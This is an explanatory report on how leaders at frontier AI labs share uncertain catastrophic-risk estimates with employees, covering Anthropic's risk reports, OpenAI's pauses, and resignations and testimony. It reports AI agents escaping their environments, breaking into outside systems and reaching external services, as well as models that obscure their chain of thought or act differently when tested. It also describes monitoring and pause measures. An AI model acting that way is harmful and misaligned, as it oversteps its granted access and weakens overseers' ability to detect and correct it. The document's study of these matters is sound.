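# How AI lab leaders communicate uncertain risk judgments to their own employees

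## What does it mean to tell staff about an uncertain risk?

Frontier developers, usually called labs in the industry, are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders think the technology could do catastrophic harm, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody knows how likely that is, because nothing of the kind has happened before. A leader can only make a risk judgment, which is a personal estimate, in numbers or in words, made without data that could settle it. The leader then has to decide how much of that judgment to share with the employees who are building the models.

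Candour means telling staff what one believes about a risk and how unsure one is. Shielding means withholding or softening that judgment. The same leader can do both in one meeting, for instance by describing a failed safety test frankly without saying how it changed their own estimate of the risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, issued in February 2026, gives one public list of the harms in question. The first is sabotage, where an AI model with wide access inside a company or government tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. The second is automated research that moves fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or that speeds up the work of AI systems with dangerous goals. The third is known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals and small groups, and the fourth is new ones from better-funded teams. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic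 risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Executives, board members, safety researchers and the engineers who use the models all day all hold judgments about these risks. The engineers' views can matter a good deal. Anthropic's February judgment on automated research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to a review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR recommended asking more people. Leaders also depend on staff to notice when a model behaves oddly and to post about it in internal channels. Anthropic admitted that it had put "only modest effort" into checking how reliable those reports are.

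Leaders learn much of what they know about risk from employees before they communicate any of it back to staff. An employee can raise a concern with someone who could act on it (voice) or withhold it (silence), and researchers have studied at length what moves employees from one to the other. An employee can also leave (exit) or report the danger to a person or body able to act, inside or outside the company (whistleblowing).

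### Facts, estimates and intentions

A leader who talks to staff about risk can share or withhold three separate things: facts, such as test results and incidents; estimates of how likely a catastrophe is; and intentions, above all what would make the company slow down.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, a news report from early September 2026, contains a fact, an estimate and some information about intentions. The fact is that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The estimate is from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (getting models to pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The report has less on intentions. OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after the break-in, and its chief scientist,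 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That is an opinion about what labs should do, and it doesn't specify what would make OpenAI pause again. An employee who hears "10%" and nothing about intentions cannot tell whether the company would stop at 15%, at 50% or never.

Even the facts about a risk are often incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into outsiders' real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, so anyone who relied on the count published in July had the wrong number. The paper also described a much wider search, of about 481 million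 transcripts, that found nothing else as severe.

Leaders may also be unable to tell staff what they intend because they have not decided. The American intelligence officer Kent (1964) described this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability*, using a briefing on a new foreign airfield. The runway's length was a fact, and the airfield's military purpose was an estimate made with about 90% confidence. Whether the other country would lengthen the runway was something "no man alive can know", since its leaders might not have made up their minds. Similarly, if a lab's leaders have never worked out what would make them stop, they have nothing to withhold, though staff may well take their silence for secrecy.

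Estimates can be uncertain because data are missing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Estimates can also be uncertain because experts interpret the same data differently. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August report and much other unpublished material. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

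Staff need to know whether a risk is uncertain because data are missing or because people disagree about what the test results mean. More testing can fill a gap in the data, and employees can ask for it, but it may do little to resolve a disagreement over interpretation. Averaging people's estimates can also hide the disagreement. If half of a leadership team puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 30%, staff who are told "about 15%" are getting an estimate that no one on the team holds.

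### Words and numbers

Leaders often put their estimates into words, and readers can take those words to mean something quite different from what the writer meant. In 1951, the CIA board that drafted the US government's intelligence estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, a member of the board, what odds that meant. Kent had been thinking of 65–35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

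His remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to qualify it with "serious" or "distinct". He also saw that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he means to. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought his scheme gave language a bogus precision, and the scheme did not prevail. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents,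 but much disagreement about other terms.

Climate science offers better evidence on how readers interpret statements of likelihood. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed list of seven phrases, each with a published numerical meaning. "Virtually certain", for example, means a chance above 99%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues ran experiments that asked members of the public what probability they thought each of the panel's statements expressed. The largest experiment, with about 10,000 people across 24 countries and 17 languages, compared the panel's usual wording with a version that put a numerical range beside each phrase. The share who read the phrases as the panel meant them was 27% with the usual wording and 40% with the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

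People read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than it meant, so likely events seemed less likely and unlikely events more likely. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that people's readings also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Showing people the numerical range helped, but six in ten still missed the intended meaning. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to use words and numbers together and to let authors narrow the range where the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

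Wording can also change what readers think of the experts. Researchers at the University of Essex surveyed more than 4,000 UK residents and found that some of the UN climate panel's terms made people think scientists were "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible", according to *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025). The same effect would be a problem at a lab, where experts sometimes are divided and staff have reason to want to know when.

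### "Very low but not negligible"

Several Anthropic risk reports call a risk "very low but not negligible", or use similar wording. A pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic's ratings were "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. The summary table has no percentages.

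The bottom phrase on Kent's chart covers roughly 2% to 12%, and the chart has no phrase for one in a thousand or one in a million. An employee told that a risk is "very low" could take it to mean any of these. If the readers in the climate experiments are a guide, some employees will imagine a higher figure than the writers had in mind, and those already worried may imagine a higher one still. But those readers were laypeople. Engineers who think about AI risk for a living may interpret the phrase more accurately, or may just be more attached to their initial interpretation.

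"Not negligible" is even harder to interpret because it depends on the stakes. Most people would ignore a one in 10,000 chance of rain, but the same chance of killing eight billion people equals 800,000 expected deaths.

Risk statements can also describe different events. Anthropic's February rating for sabotage covered catastrophes substantially enabled by the misaligned actions of one model, Claude Opus 4.6 (roughly, actions that go against its makers' intentions). Hubinger was talking about AI in general over ten years. A person can believe both statements, but an employee who misses the difference in scope will conclude that somebody is being dishonest. Anthropic's own description of the event also changed, from "catastrophic outcomes" from sabotage in February to "significantly harmful outcomes" in an April update on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone comparing ratings across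 those documents first has to check that the ratings cover the same event.

In August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's individual claims added up to "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. So a reader cannot tell from the word "low" alone how much the chance rose and how much confidence fell. The company's February rating for new weapons had separated chance from confidence.

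The argument behind the August rating also depends on such words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month argued that severe, widespread, undetected misalignment was "very unlikely", and that the harm from it was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". As thezvi explained, the method multiplies the chance that the problem exists, the harm if it does, and the share of the harm that nobody prevents. If one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1% and thinks 40% of the harm would get through, the result is 0.4% of the full harm. If another reader takes it as 10% and thinks half would get through, the result is 5%, more than twelve times as much from the same two phrases.

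Agreement on a phrase can also hide doubts about the reasons for it. In a March review, METR (2026) accepted "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but found weaknesses in the reasoning, including the chance that the model behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with "very low" for the risk from automated research if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, and that it agreed only because of evidence from after the model's release. The facts behind a judgment can also turn out to be wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic downgraded a February verdict after it emerged that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors.

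### One in a hundred, or one in ten

Numbers avoid some of this trouble, but a leader can still give two very different ones for the same belief. Suppose the leader thinks that every major release carries a chance *p* of disaster, and that the company will make *n* releases. The chance of getting through one release safely is 1 − *p*. If the releases are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

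1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and ten releases, that is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

A leader can tell the team about to ship the next model that the risk is "one in a hundred", and tell the whole company that the risk over the next ten models is "about one in ten". Neither statement is a lie, but the first sounds less alarming, and a leader who wants to keep staff calm can choose it. Staff can compare the two figures only if the leader says what period and how many releases each one covers.

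Independence is a strong assumption, because the same company builds the releases with much the same methods and safeguards. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the company's basic safety method has a hidden flaw, and that each release has a 10% chance of disaster if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Before the first release, the chance of disaster from any one release is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster over ten releases is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. In the extreme case, where a shared flaw is certain to cause disaster either at the first release or never, the total chance stays at 1% however many releases follow.

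A clean record also means something different in the two cases. If releases are independent and *p* is known to be 1%, the eleventh release still carries a 1% risk after ten without an incident. If the worry is a hidden flaw, ten releases without an incident lower the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to about 3.7%, so staff have some reason to relax.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant. If models gain abilities faster than safeguards improve, *p* rises. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles with each release, the cumulative chance over seven releases is about 12%.

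### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what leaders tell staff stays inside the company, and the people who disclose it usually have something to gain. Leaked memos are the most direct evidence because they preserve the words staff read. But leakers choose which memos to release and when, and memos about disputes leak more often than routine ones. Leaders who expect a leak may also write with the press in mind.

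Resignation statements have a similar slant, since people who leave over danger are not typical of those who stay. Axios reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". His statement is good evidence of what he had concluded, but weak evidence of what his managers had told him. Silence from other former employees also proves little, because some may have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Current staff may fear retaliation, such as dismissal or the loss of equity, and those who have seen it happen to a colleague may go quiet too, which is known as a chilling effect.

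Witnesses in court speak under oath and face cross-examination, sometimes with their old emails in front of them. They answer only what the lawyers ask, often years after the events, in a case that one side brought to win. In interviews, leaders choose their words for an audience that includes investors and regulators. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, as saying that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

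Politicians can sometimes get a company to disclose details it had not volunteered, though they too have a case to argue. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, used the company's own reply to point out that the earliest of its security incidents dated from April 2026 and had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident, which Anthropic described that September, was even earlier, from January.

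Company publications are the most detailed source on what a lab officially believes, but the company decides what goes into them. Outside review helps, though the company also has some control over its limits. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the November review, METR had much wider access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

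## How do AI lab leaders talk to their staff about danger?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. He described the talks in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Staff call each one a "Dario Vision Quest", or DVQ, a name Amodei tried to resist because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote. He brings a document of three or four pages, talks through three or four topics, such as the models Anthropic is producing, its products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then answers questions. A large fraction of the company, which had about 2,500 employees at the time of the interview, attends in person or online.

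Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells staff what he thinks and what the company's leadership thinks. If he keeps the two apart, staff can tell when he is more or less worried than his colleagues, which they couldn't learn from a single company position. He prefers speaking to everyone at once because a message loses a lot when it passes through six levels of managers.

Between talks, Amodei writes in his own channel on the company's Slack. Some posts answer employees' questions, and others address worries from internal staff surveys. He told Patel that he wants a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening". He contrasted this with "corpo speak", the defensive style he thinks leaders often need in public. He said he can be "entirely unfiltered" with colleagues he trusts.

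This is Amodei's own public account of his candour as chief executive. It is good evidence that the channel exists but much weaker evidence of what staff hear about danger, because he did not list catastrophic risk among his usual topics and gave no example of a risk estimate he had shared. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compared Amodei's approach to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater. Dalio wants employees to criticise even senior colleagues openly, and some critics think such a culture makes people more guarded.

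Anthropic's head of growth described how staff share information on a podcast that Business Insider reported on in April 2026, in a story relayed by the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Every employee has a personal Slack channel called a "notebook", used much like a feed on X, for posting what they are thinking about and working on. Colleagues can read these notebooks, including those of the research organisation. An engineer can therefore find out how a test went without waiting for Amodei to bring it up, but staff still depend on Amodei to share his own estimates and intentions.

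The head of growth encourages employees to "argue with Dario". After one company-wide meeting, an employee who disliked something Amodei had said went straight to Amodei's notebook and told him he should not have put it that way, and a debate followed. The story comes from an executive who has reason to make the company sound attractive, and it has passed through two news outlets. The account also omits what the argument was about and whether Amodei changed his mind. Still, it is a specific case of an employee contradicting the chief executive in front of colleagues, which Amodei's own interview does not provide.

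### OpenAI and the August pause

OpenAI paused training of its strongest models twice in the second half of 2026. It has published its reasons in some detail, but has said much less about how leaders explained the pauses to the researchers whose work stopped.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it acted because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety rules.

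Researchers must have noticed the slowdown well before that. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and safety and alignment work had priority. Researchers could tell from a stalled experiment that something was wrong, but they would need a manager to explain how worried the leadership was. The announcement contains nothing about a memo or meeting that gave such an explanation.

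OpenAI has explained in detail what would halt one experiment, but an employee could still have no idea what would halt the whole programme or restart it. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For the large run still on hold, OpenAI said only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

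The pause set back OpenAI's research, which gives staff some reason to take it seriously. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and released it in early September.

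### Pachocki's essay

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, a long argument for caution (Pachocki, 2026). He did not address it to staff in particular, but he wrote about OpenAI's research priorities and about choices his colleagues make every day, so they are clearly part of the audience.

Pachocki began by describing a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after seeing the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models. They spent the night trying to come to terms with the prospect of machines smarter than people and wondering how to alert anyone else. Three years later, he had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, where AI increasingly drives its own development. He called for "extreme caution" and said he was concerned that no one was prepared.

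He argues that the weaknesses of OpenAI's alignment methods are a reason to worry. One method rewards good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. Another builds on the decent behaviour a model has picked up from human text, but under hard enough training the model can learn to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to whatever goal it is pursuing. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations, so they have to watch it.

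OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids training directly on that text so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

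He also said the best argument he knew against slowing down was that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other people's AI. He accepted that need but would not let it "become an excuse for recklessness". He admitted that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he does not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the field.

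The essay gives no probability of catastrophe, but its argument may be more useful to many employees than a number would be. A researcher who thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is holding up well can dispute that step of the argument with evidence, which nobody can do with a bare "10%". Pachocki was vaguer about OpenAI's intentions, saying it would withhold further scaling "as needed".

The chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" appeared in a personal essay, and OpenAI later quoted it in a statement on AI policy. In the same statement, the company promised to work for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. An employee could reasonably take this as a sign that the chief scientist was not speaking only for himself.

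### Altman's meeting and the September pause

Soon afterwards, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing the development of its most advanced systems, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (11 September 2026). Siddiqui (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report of the same meeting, added in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

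Both accounts are second-hand and short. "Open to slowing" expresses some intention but commits OpenAI to very little, and if the plan depends on competitors, staff also need to know what happens if those competitors refuse. The meeting followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, so Altman was talking to people who had already heard warnings from their own colleagues. Axios described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how fast to go. Siddiqui also noted that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A sceptical employee might have wondered how much of the interest in slowing came from concern about safety rather than from this shortage.

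In the second pause, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An AI agent working on a training task that involved searching had exploited a misconfigured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 relayed these details from OpenAI's own account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

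This pause was easier to explain than the one in August because it had a specific fault and a specific repair, so a researcher could see roughly what had to happen before work resumed. The August pause depended on a judgment about whether the company had enough evidence of alignment, and people can disagree about that indefinitely.

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI. If this happens, researchers would be able to read and criticise a written argument for why a particular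 run may proceed, which they couldn't do in August.

### Who decides to stop?

In a post in early September, OpenAI also described how far it had automated its own research. It stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). It added that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with problems, because AI agents now handled much of that troubleshooting. People from different teams also met and talked at those sessions, so a company that drops them loses some informal chances to hear that something looks wrong.

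OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence for safety falls short, the company may stop training or withhold a release.

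OpenAI employees have a formal part in one of these decisions, whether to disclose an incident publicly. Any employee can nominate an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about publishing it. In early September, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that this was "the big issue". On 16 September OpenAI published one, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The right to nominate incidents does not extend to decisions about training or releasing a model.

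The November document also states bluntly that, at this stage of research, OpenAI cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The company applies the same caution to its own staff's tools. By default, employees who write software with its coding assistant must use a checker that hands risky-looking actions back to them. This is also a form of risk communication, and employees probably encounter it more often than anything Altman or Pachocki writes.

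日本時事新聞 reported that models OpenAI staff are trying out before release can access the company's source code and internal Slack. OpenAI monitors all of this use and called giving models this access a major change in risk. The access also complicates candour, since a model could read a frank post about its own weaknesses.

### Risk reports and staff surveys

Employees also read what their company publishes, including Anthropic's risk reports and the system cards that labs release with new models to report test results. The wording of these documents is fixed, so staff can quote it to a manager months later, which is difficult with a remark from a meeting.

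Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework that names abilities they would treat as dangerous, such as serious help with biological weapons, and describes how they would respond. Their employees can look up these official thresholds, but they can't learn from the frameworks how likely the company's leaders think a catastrophe is, or how those leaders talk about it in meetings. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote in a 2018 letter to Tesla staff, quoted by Digital Today, that information should take the shortest path needed to get the job done, regardless of the chain of command. His advice was about building cars, so it is weak evidence of how xAI handles doubts about AI.

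Information also passes from staff to leaders at Anthropic, which has asked employees whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it surveyed 16 of them about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. According to the model's system card, none ended up believing that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

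The next survey, which Anthropic gave to 18 people in April about Claude Mythos Preview, was less reassuring. One respondent thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tools. For the previous model, the numbers had dropped after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected they would drop again, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

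Following up makes sense because "drop-in replacement" is a demanding standard, and someone who answers a survey in a hurry may have an easier one in mind. But the person asking "are you sure?" works for the employer, and a yes on the survey could mean costly new safeguards. If a company goes back only to the people who said yes, it will correct their mistakes but not those of the people who said no, so the number of yes answers can only go down. A fairer method would be to question some people from both groups and publish the numbers from before and after the follow-up.

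The samples are also small. If one in ten of the relevant employees believed a model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16), so a result of zero is compatible with quite a few dissenters. Asking more people, as METR recommended, would reduce this error but would not fix one-sided follow-up. The April figures are also useful to staff, because an employee who privately thinks a model has crossed the threshold can see that at least one colleague agrees.

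### Estimates, reasons and replies

These channels differ in whether leaders give an estimate of the danger, whether they give reasons, and whether staff can answer back.

| Channel | Estimate of the risk | Reasons | Can staff answer back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's fortnightly talk | No example on record | Yes, by his own account | Yes, in questions and on Slack |
| Anthropic's risk reports | In words | Yes, at length | Partly, through surveys and internal posts |
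| Altman's September meeting | None reported | Only in outline | Not reported |
| Pachocki's essay | In words | Yes, in detail | Not through the essay itself |
| OpenAI's announcement of the August pause | None | Yes | Not through the announcement itself |

Estimates are the weakest part of what leaders tell staff about danger, though leaders can produce them. Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. But this was a forecast of ability, and nothing in his description of the talks to staff suggests that they get a forecast of catastrophe with a probability, a time limit and an explanation of what could make it wrong.

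Anthropic's employees do have a personal estimate from one of their own leaders, Evan Hubinger, but he gave it in a public post on X. He put it above 10%, in support of a colleague who was resigning. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported.

Leaders do better at explaining their reasons, but even a candid leader may have no good reason to give. Amodei worries that some critical decision will reach him as a half-page memo, with two minutes to choose between A and B, and that he will pick B because he has to eat lunch.

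The evidence that employees can challenge their leaders is a custom at Anthropic and a written policy at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, commits the company to "expect, value, and protect" good-faith disagreement about decisions. It also asks employees to escalate safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. An employee can cite the policy if a manager objects. However, the policy doesn't show how Altman reacts when someone contradicts him, whereas Anthropic employees can read Amodei's past arguments with staff in his notebook.

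## Do leaders tell staff more than they tell the public?

Employees of the leading labs have made two accusations against their leaders that seem hard to reconcile. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that leaders are more frightened than they sound in public, so colleagues hear things the rest of the world does not. In November, unnamed employees said that executives have lost touch with dangers their own researchers can see.

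### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported.

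His other criticisms were narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the safety work at both of his employers inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he believed Anthropic staff understand the stakes but race anyway, because they expect no rival to act as responsibly.

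Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

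Coxon's charge about private fear is hard to check because he named no executive and quoted no private remark. "Privately" could mean over lunch or in a company-wide talk like Amodei's, which much of Anthropic hears. Coxon's time at Anthropic was also short. He put it at four months, but some critics say six weeks, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger posted that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI, posted in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. "In general," he added, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

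Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these fears, but neither said that executives hide them from the press. Marks's remark about seniority comes closest to saying so, since it implies that the people who speak for the company are among the most afraid. But they could be more afraid without knowing anything that junior staff don't. Anthropic's founders started the company largely because of these dangers, and if worried people joined first, they would now be the most senior.

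Anthropic's official response was much calmer. The company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, paddo reported. The best-documented gap in the episode is between Anthropic's reassuring official statement and the frightening personal one from its head of alignment science that week, and both were public.

### Amodei's reply

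Amodei answered within days, in an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry should slow down to let safety research catch up. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He also warned that the internet could fall to swarms of rogue AI agents, perhaps within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*).

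The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In another interview that day he went further than Coxon, who had accused executives only of choosing sensible-sounding words. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. The phrase alone doesn't make clear whether he was including Anthropic.

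Amodei's agreement with Coxon did not extend to the remedy. A comparison of the two texts by paddo showed that Coxon thought a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to any private company making this decision. In Amodei's essay, Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

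Amodei had earlier given a reason for measured language other than concealment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, he asked people to discuss risks in "a careful and well-considered manner" and to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. He called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. A leader who follows this advice will sound calmer on television than in private with a worried colleague, even if his estimate of the risk is the same. Amodei has also said that he is unfiltered only with colleagues he trusts, so some difference in tone is undisputed.

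### The hearing in New York

Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council on 5 October. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), he appeared voluntarily, while two other former lab researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

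Coxon also testified that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Outsiders could in principle verify this claim, but not a report of private fear. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), which covers his testimony, contains no example of an executive saying one thing at work and another to the press, so the hearing did little to strengthen the original charge.

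The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", then said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Three of the four witnesses at the New York City Council hearing had policy jobs, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Anthropic's chief executive had given the press a numerical risk estimate the year before, and a senior colleague of Graham's had posted one four weeks earlier. Graham quoted neither, which suggests that labs treat such numbers as personal opinions that their representatives don't repeat when they testify.

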